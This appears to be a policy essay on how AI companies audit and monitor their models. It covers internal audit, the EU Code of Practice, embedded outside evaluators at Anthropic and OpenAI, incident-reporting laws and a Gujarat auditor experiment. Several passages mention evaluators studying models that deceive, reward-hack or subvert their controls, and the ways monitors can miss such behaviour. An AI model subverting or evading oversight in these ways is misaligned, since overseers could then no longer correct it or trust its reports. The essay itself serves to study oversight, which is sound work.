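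Monitoring is part of the systems around the model. Auditors would check whether the logs capture the relevant conversations, whether alerts lead to action, and whether staff can contain a fault under real conditions. Existing methods for auditing computer systems cover much of this, so the company needs fewer AI specialists than it would to audit the model. Such an audit can show whether the company would notice the model misbehaving, but not how often the model misbehaves.

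A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two, which auditors call co-sourcing. Employees know how the company works in practice and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may doubt that they judge their own company impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner. However, the company has to share very sensitive information with the firm, which may know little about the company's technology and has a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consulting. Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists as needed. Companies can change the arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced unit to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

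Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major AI models came out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, three would be released between annual audits. But every audit takes up the time of the people under review, and quarterly audits would keep pulling safety staff away from safety work. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual reviews for stable things such as decision-making structures, extra reviews after serious incidents, and automated checks where the data allow. Auditors can also do short unscheduled reviews, which take six to eight weeks.

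An audit that takes six to eight weeks is much too slow to catch a bad chatbot update, which a shipping team with good monitoring tools might catch within a day. An audit is more useful afterwards, for finding out why the monitors missed the bad update and whether they would miss the next one.

The last choice is how much access to give auditors. If they read only policies and organisation charts, they learn what the company intends. Detailed procedures let them judge whether a control is well designed, but to find out whether it works they need incident records, interviews and often the logs. Wider access raises the risk of a leak, and a stolen model could do far more damage than stolen business records. Companies can reduce that risk with secure rooms and short, supervised sessions. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access of this kind to the private reasoning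 of two of its models. If a company refuses access even on these terms, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

### Who is responsible under the EU's Code of Practice

European regulators have put much of this division of labour into a Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. Companies can show that they comply by following the Code or in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules. The Commission expects the Code's safety section to concern only a small number of companies.

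Commitment 8 in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs:

- **Oversight** of the company's risk management goes to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks goes to the executives who run research or product development, and includes managing the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** goes to at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also be responsible for research or product development.
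- **Assurance** that the whole system is adequate goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate.

The Commission presumes that a company that follows this allocation has met the requirement. Companies can use other allocations, and smaller companies have lighter duties in every role except ownership.

The executive in the third job monitors the company's risk management, which is different from reading a chatbot's conversations. But the job also includes conducting risk assessments, and the Code counts monitoring after release as part of assessing risk. The analysts who read conversations would therefore fit most naturally under that executive, outside the shipping team.

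In July 2026, OpenAI adopted an arrangement in which the head of safety reports to a vice-president of research and safety. An arrangement like this would not match the Commission's template unless another executive was responsible for monitoring, though it could still be lawful.

The template leaves the response to a serious incident with the heads of research and product, who share the shipping team's knowledge of the system and its conflict of interest. The chief risk officer watches how they respond, but Commitment 8 doesn't require the company to give that officer stop authority. Commitment 8 is stronger on resources, because companies that sign it agree to give the people in these jobs suitable staff, money, information and computing power. The computing power would make a real difference to the analyst whose computing came out of the product budget.

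### What companies have put in writing

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* provides the best comparison of companies' own arrangements. Its researchers work mainly at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They graded twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, taken from practice in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the company never mentioned to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and promises with "may" scored lower than promises with "will". One researcher scored the governance section, and two others reviewed all the scores.

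The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied the best commitment on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, the highest such score in any part of the study. The researchers think AI companies could borrow good governance from older industries but mostly haven't.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to independent internal audit, though it was unclear whether the auditors would examine the AI risks themselves or only the paperwork. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%. For oversight by a board committee, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less.

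OpenAI's two scores are an odd combination because, on paper, its board had a committee that could reverse a decision but no internal audit unit to tell the committee whether the reports it received were sound.

Schuett noted in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal audit units, so a zero for Amazon or Meta probably means the company had not connected its auditors to its AI framework. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists, and a company can promise an audit and then choose weak auditors. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

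The table shows what four companies had written when the researchers graded them.

| Company | Body or officer | Answers to | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends; leadership can decide without it |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors | The full board | Reviews decisions, which the board may reverse |
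| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | Decides together with the chief executive |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board | Not specified | Receives the decision and safety reports before release; no stated veto |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Senior executives chosen to manage AI risk | Not specified | Make the decisions |

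In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its framework, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and published a long explanation of why. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff. If OpenAI followed the graded process when it held back Astra in August 2026, the advisory group made a recommendation, the leadership decided, and the board could have overruled the decision.

None of these bodies is clearly a separate monitoring unit. OpenAI's advisory group comes closest to effective challenge, but it couldn't stop anything on its own. Anthropic's officer had that power, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them. Someone who approves a release and then oversees it has a reason to hope it goes well. Anthropic partly allowed for this by letting staff report policy breaches anonymously to the officer and promising a way to take complaints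 about the officer to the directors.

Anthropic's trust has a slower influence through its power to elect directors. According to Fortune, the trust elected a majority of the board by October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. That gives it a say in who oversees the executives, though electing directors is poorly suited to dealing with one bad update.

Google DeepMind became harder to assess when it revised its framework. An earlier version named three councils that might review decisions, and the later version replaced their names with the vague phrase in the table. The councils may still meet, and an employee with a warning might know where to take it, but nobody outside the company could check that it got there.

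### Objections to a separate unit

One objection is that people outside the shipping team won't understand the model. Schuett's 2022 article reports complaints that second-line staff at banks often lacked the skill to challenge the first line, and sometimes didn't realise that they saw only what the first line chose to show them. A chief risk officer hired from a bank may not know how changing the reward in training affects a chatbot.

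Defenders reply that companies can train auditors in AI, train AI specialists in auditing, and bring in outside experts for the hardest questions. Anthropic has set up a team to look for ways its own alignment methods could fail, which suggests that technically strong people will take a job criticising their colleagues' work. Gomez and colleagues caution that someone who moves from a safety team into audit should wait before auditing controls they helped design. This reply is more convincing for auditing than for monitoring. An auditor needs little knowledge of machine learning to count how many of fifty planted conversations reach an executive, but a monitor may need a great deal to decide whether forty real conversations reveal a fault.

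Critics also say that separate units duplicate work. The shipping team will still keep its own dashboards, so the risk officer's analysts may study the same alerts, auditors may question both groups, and the board may receive three reports that use different terms. Schuett calls the result "assurance fatigue". Extra checkers can make a company less safe if each group assumes another has dealt with a problem.

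The usual answer to duplicated work is coordination. The IIA requires the head of audit to find out what other checkers inside and outside the company are doing, and Schuett suggests they share definitions and submit joint reports where they can. He also argues that for catastrophic risks some duplication is better than a gap. That seems right, but engineers still lose time answering the same question twice. The chatbot company could save some of that time by letting both groups use the same logs and dashboards, while the risk officer's analysts choose their own sample of conversations to read.

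The hardest objection to answer is that a separate unit's staff still work for the company. If an analyst is paid partly in shares, a failed launch costs her money whichever executive she reports to. Her next promotion may depend on people who wanted the launch. Schuett's 2022 article cites research from other industries in which internal auditors sided with the managers they were supposed to check. It also cites a common perception that internal auditors step in too late.

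Giving the board control over hiring, dismissal and budgets removes the strongest forms of pressure, and a protected route to the directors helps with other forms. Schuett would add outside auditors but not rely on them alone, because they may lack context, companies may withhold sensitive information from them, and they usually see only a snapshot. These measures protect the analyst from the head of the shipping team. They protect her much less if the directors want the update to stay, because the directors appoint the people she would appeal to.

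## The case for monitors from outside the company

Every internal reporting channel ends with the company's directors, so people who favour outside monitoring want monitors whom the company can't promote, dismiss or silence. They think an employee will eventually soften a finding her company would rather not hear, often without noticing. Even if she doesn't, the public can't tell an honest internal report from a dishonest one.

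Some invented figures show how much credibility matters. Suppose people outside the company think there is a 20% chance that the update does serious harm, and the monitors then announce that they found no serious problem. If the monitors would announce a real problem 95% of the time, the chance of serious harm drops to about 1%. If they would announce it only half the time, the chance drops to 11%:

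0.2 × 0.5 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.11

The analyst may be 95% reliable, but strangers have no reason to assume so, and her all-clear does little to reassure them. This also hurts an honest company, which can't get credit for a safe model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar reason for inviting outsiders in. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable, but some of its evidence would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

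Outside monitors need access as well as independence. A monitor who misses half of all serious faults because the company withheld the logs reassures the public no more than one who hides half of those faults. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring in on-site outside evaluators, who are supposed to have both access and independence.

### Two pledges and a consulting firm

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that committed the company to having evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the promise of "employee-like access" to internal systems and reports that details of the attack on Hugging Face had just shaken the field.

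On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first on-site evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The tasks listed in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) include attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says on-site evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about releasing it, talk directly to employees and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

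Accenture is an odd choice for a job that requires independence. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, it already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will also pay for the evaluation directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but the partners who run this business might be more worried about losing them.

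METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, is a better fit. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six people got company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive material, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions.

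There is some evidence that METR can be blunt without being punished for it. In May 2026, after reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, METR said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. One case doesn't prove much, particularly as Anthropic had just publicly promised to find evaluators, but the company could easily have punished METR for the criticism and did not.

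### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI began with a document on what outside assessors should do, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that under the document, assessors would examine the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. Each safety case has to state its assumptions and the risk that remains. Assessors would check whether the evidence is sound and whether staff had kept to the conditions in the argument. The document covers training, evaluation, internal use and use by customers.

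On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research's assignment, at four months, is the longest of those with a published length. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the controls meant to keep them aligned. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) divides this into four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

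Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The team can also read selected tests, safety-case documents and many transcripts from earlier runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

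METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. It can sample saved versions of the model and the monitors' records, and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a test of the monitoring system itself. Of the four assignments, this test is the closest to the work of the auditor who plants fifty conversations and counts how many go undetected.

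Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and repeats a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Whether or not that report is true, a firm that hopes to be bought by its client has a reason to be agreeable.

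### How the terms compare

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | METR assesses risk; Accenture tests models, alignment and safeguards | A set subject for each assessor |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, records and staff |
| Duration | Five-year investment plan with Accenture | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo Research |
| Payment | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
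| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can say so | OpenAI can request removals; Apollo Research and Transluce can say how these affect their conclusions |
| Staff conversations | On-site evaluators can talk directly to employees | Apollo Research needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what staff tell it |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Apollo Research publishes two reports; Transluce publishes results on released models only |

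The companies' rules on redaction are more alike than their rules on access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and shows how redaction works in practice. It opens with a notice that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

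The right to disclose redactions is a clever protection because Anthropic can hide evidence but can't hide that it has done so, and a long list of redactions would embarrass it. The arrangement also left room for disagreement. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low but thought its models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Still, readers can't check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is a real improvement only if METR deserves that trust.

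The rules on conversations matter more for catching an ignored warning. An engineer at the chatbot company might mention to an outside evaluator over lunch that the team changed the reward in training. Under Apollo Research's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, the evaluator could publish this only if the company formally confirmed it or she found it independently, for example in the training records. If the company refused to confirm it, she could report the refusal, but she might have to leave out what the engineer told her.

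An engineer with a concern might also never speak to an outside evaluator. OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo Research can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reports. An engineer with a complaint about the company is unlikely to want OpenAI involved, especially after it dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute partly about contact with METR. Schuett wanted internal auditors to be a safe place for worried employees to go, and these outside evaluators would struggle to offer that.

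If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then go to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least some directors will see everything Transluce found, including results on internal models that the public won't see. However, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. Whoever makes the final decision in a dispute between OpenAI and Transluce is therefore likely to have close ties to OpenAI.

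### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. People tell colleagues things they would not put in a safety case, so an evaluator who read the messages might find the warning that a manager later turned into a concern about tone. Von Arx also values interviews because employees point out what evaluators have missed.

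OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review.

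Defenders of the pilots have a stronger case when they compare them with the terms OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to submit publications for written approval, and classed both the testers' own work and the contract terms as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator would have needed permission even to tell the public what restrictions it worked under. Apollo Research and Transluce have now published their main conditions before starting, and OpenAI can't ask Apollo Research to remove a finding from its report merely because it is unfavourable.

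The pilots also give outsiders material they could rarely see before, such as training checkpoints and monitoring records. Mowshowitz criticises the programme but thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and useful questions when nobody was forcing it to act. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, with deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

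The pilots are therefore a considerable advance on 2025, but they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce had just signed its agreement and had good reason to be polite about it, yet it wrote that its access "is not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI could reasonably have promised six weeks of limited access as a first step, but it promised employee-like access.

### The White House Accord

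The two companies have also made a promise to the US government. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's summary, companies pledged in the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI described its November pilots as part of keeping its commitments under the Accord.

Mowshowitz finds that plausible. A promise to partner with an evaluator is much easier to keep than a promise of employee-like access, because a six-week review by a handful of visitors would count as partnering. Mowshowitz worried more that OpenAI cited the Accord without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September, which looked like a retreat to the weaker promise. Any vague joint commitment carries this risk, because a company can come to measure its more ambitious commitments against it. A useful successor to the Accord would specify what evaluators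 can see, who chooses them, and what happens if a company ends the arrangement after a bad report.

### Mostly before release

Most of this work concerns models that customers haven't yet used. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, which fits the work of METR, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Transluce will publish results only on released models, but it is examining OpenAI's tests of those models, not monitoring how they affect customers. At Anthropic, METR has been assessing risks such as the automation of AI research. Accenture's tests of safeguards are probably more relevant to customers, because safeguards protect the public after release.

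An outsider on one of OpenAI's pilots would therefore probably not have seen the analyst's forty conversations. There are sensible reasons to start with training. A model that learns to subvert its controls could do great damage before any customer uses it, and the companies already use their most capable models internally. Privacy is also a difficulty, since the man who believes his neighbours can hear his thoughts never agreed to let a visiting researcher read about it. A company would need to remove names or get consent before sharing such conversations widely.

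Even so, the programmes leave the monitoring of released models largely to the company. OpenAI's September document lists use by customers as an area for assessment, so the company could extend the pilots without changing its principles. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice already agree, as part of monitoring after release, to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Evaluators can use that access to simulate a deluded user and see how the model responds, but not to find out how many real users are deluded.

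### Incident reports to governments

An evaluator can work inside a company only while the company allows it. A law can require the company to report certain incidents to a government office it doesn't control, whether or not it lets evaluators in. California's SB 53 does this for advanced AI models, and the EU's AI Act does it for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines.

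| | California, SB 53 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
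| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement by the Commission since 2 August 2026 |

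Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy. Under California's law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, it happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

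The chatbot update would almost certainly not trigger a report in California, because nobody stole the weights, the company didn't lose control of the model, and even a serious fight with the neighbours would fall far short of a catastrophe. It might trigger one in Europe, where the Code covers serious harm to mental health. If the man had a breakdown and the model probably contributed to it, a company that had signed the Code would have 15 days to report. But the deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that never connects the sister's support form with the update has nothing to report. This gives a company that would rather not make the connection a legal reason to leave the form unread.

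A reporting duty mainly helps people inside the company pass a warning up. It can give the analyst more leverage, because her manager can no longer treat a reportable incident as an internal matter of tone. It does little to help anyone notice the incident. California must also give the public a way to report, which could help, but only for the same short list of grave events.

The public has learned little from either system so far. California exempts the individual reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised annual summaries until 1 January 2027. The AI Act has no equivalent schedule for publishing reports on general-purpose models. OpenAI published the six misalignment reports of September 2026 under its own framework, so it chose what went into them.

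### Secrecy

Companies worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. The worry is fair, because evaluators with deep access become attractive targets for thieves. METR's *Updates* disclose two security incidents in 2026. In one, someone stole a key for using public models, and in the other, someone systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

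Outside evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks with ordinary precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Much of the sensitive material also never has to leave the company if evaluators work on its machines in its offices, as at Anthropic and OpenAI.

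Apollo Research points out that secrecy can even be a reason to use outside monitors, because they can vouch for a developer's claim without revealing the evidence behind it.

Outside evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. If the chatbot company saw the messages an evaluator planned to send, it could train the model to handle those messages and leave the rest of the fault in place. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) treats privacy as a problem for both sides and explores solutions that use cryptography and special hardware. In principle, a sealed computer could run a secret test on a secret model and release only the score. This would suit a fixed set of questions, but it wouldn't help an evaluator who needs to read conversations, notice something odd and ask an engineer about it.

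### Speed

Outside reviews take a long time to arrange and finish, so, like internal audits, they are too slow to catch a bad update. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, argues that independent evaluators lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests. Apollo Research's four months are longer than the typical gap between major models, which Gomez and colleagues put at roughly 110 days. Transluce's six weeks run into January, and OpenAI then sees the report before the public does.

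The best reply is that much of the delay comes from negotiating access anew for every review. An evaluator who already has a login, a desk and agreed rules can begin on the day a complaint arrives. METR tried part of this approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed four companies as a whole, rather than a particular model, and designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals regardless of releases. The companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

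A standing arrangement would be faster, but even six people can't read millions of conversations a day, and nobody is proposing that they replace the company's own alerts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments complement but can't replace internal safety work. The Forum has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is right for daily monitoring. Outsiders are more useful for reviewing a sample they choose themselves, following up complaints, and finding out whether the company acts on its alerts.

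### Who pays

OpenAI's 2025 terms rule out any payment that depends on the result of an assessment, but an evaluator who relies on a company's fees still has to worry about losing next year's contract.

Some evaluators avoid fees altogether. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot. METR is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can grow without companies' money. But METR does use large numbers of free tokens to run the companies' models, and it needs a company's permission to study its internal systems. Donors can't provide this access, so a company's strongest threat against an unpaid evaluator is to withdraw it, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given up the power to do that.

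Donations also have limits for funding a whole industry's evaluations. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year building up evaluation with Accenture. Donors may lose interest, or may have strong views of their own about AI. Evaluators already receive some public money. METR's supporters include the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

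Companies could instead pay evaluators through a pooled fund. Suppose, with invented figures, that five AI companies each paid $40 million a year into a fund whose trustees chose the evaluators and assigned them to companies. A company that disliked its report couldn't cut the evaluator's fee or hire a more lenient one. It could still leave a voluntary fund and take away a fifth of the money, so the arrangement would be much stronger if a law required the payments and guaranteed the evaluators access. The trustees would need protection too, since a company that could choose them would soon regain its influence over the evaluators. As part of an experiment, regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors.

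## Do reviewers report more honestly when the people they review do not control them?

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm visits the factory three times a year, measures the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the factory and the regulator. The factory chooses and pays the firm. The High Court, which set up the system, tried to limit this conflict of interest. For example, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

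These safeguards didn't achieve much. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all considered the audits unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but visiting a textile factory (the most common kind) and testing its samples properly would have cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably making up readings.

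### Who picks and pays the auditor

For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator put a random half of 473 factories under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
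- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old rules. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of those factories, so the researchers could compare the auditors' readings with a second set taken there at nearly the same time.

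Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

The next table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from the researchers' estimates. Its last row assumes that auditors erred only in the factories' favour.

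| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Share of auditors' passes that were false | 34% | 8% |

About one in three passing results was wrong under the old rules, compared with one in twelve under the new ones. People who favour outside monitoring of AI models hope for a similar gain in credibility.

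The new rules didn't simply attract more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Comparing each firm with itself, the researchers found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass under the new rules. The same firms, in the same months, were stricter with factories that had no say in hiring them. (When the researchers also used the colleges' readings to allow for real differences in pollution, the estimate within each firm was similar to the overall one but too imprecise to be sure of.)

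About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That is a modest fall compared with how widely readings normally vary. Most of it came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects how the regulator punishes offenders. It ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of its actions against factories at over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of those against factories just over it. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. Capping their readings shrinks the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

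Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the results come from two years in one Indian state, that other industries may differ, and that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Independence or checking?

The first two parts of the reform made auditors independent of the factories, and the other two checked the auditors' work and rewarded accuracy. The researchers had too few factories to test each part separately, so they introduced all four together. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from independence.

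Checking may matter a great deal. At the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, reported pollution at factories under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other factories. It had been falling until then, and nothing suggests that the factories became dirtier. But the researchers introduced the bonus for every auditor under the new rules at the same time, so something else that changed that month could have caused the jump.

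A second hint comes from factories under the old rules, which still chose and paid their auditors. After the colleges checked one of an audit firm's factories in this group, the firm's later reports on such factories became more accurate. The checks didn't affect anyone's pay, and the auditors were no more independent than before, so independence can't explain the improvement. The researchers call this evidence tentative. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when staff faced a reasonable chance of an audit.

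The most relevant evidence that Duflo and colleagues cite on independence alone comes from a credit-rating agency. Griffin and Tang compared the agency's business-oriented team, which issued ratings, with its surveillance team, which reviewed them. The surveillance team judged complicated bundles of debt more accurately, and the size of the difference predicted later downgrades. This is close to separate internal monitoring, since both teams worked for the same company. However, staff were not randomly assigned to the teams, so the surveillance team may have been more accurate for other reasons, such as greater skill.

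The two halves of the reform, making auditors independent of the factories and checking their work, also depend on each other. If no one checked their work, auditors with a guaranteed fee could still invent readings or take bribes from factories. Auditors who are checked but depend on factories for work still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Gujarat is therefore strong evidence for combining independence with checking. A company that moved its monitors to a new boss but never reread a sample of their work would be adopting only independence, which no one has shown to work alone.

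### Reporting to the board

In Gujarat, the auditors became independent of the factories they audited, but an internal auditor who reports to the board still works alongside the managers she reviews. An experiment on how internal auditors behave in that position produced an awkward result.

Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, asked 172 experienced internal auditors to rate the risk of fraud. Those who reported to the audit committee, the directors who oversee a company's accounts and auditors, gave lower ratings than those who reported to management. This was unexpected, because professional standards favour a direct line to the board, which should make auditors more willing to report a high risk.

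Norman and colleagues attribute this to fear. Auditors saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk to the committee than to management, and those threats led them to lower their ratings. One plausible reason is that an auditor who warns a manager can work with him to fix the problem, but an auditor who gives directors the same warning is accusing the manager. If the chatbot company's analyst tells the head of the shipping team that the update feeds delusions, he may be annoyed. If she tells the board, he may have to explain himself to the people who can dismiss him, and if she is wrong, the directors will remember that she raised a false alarm.

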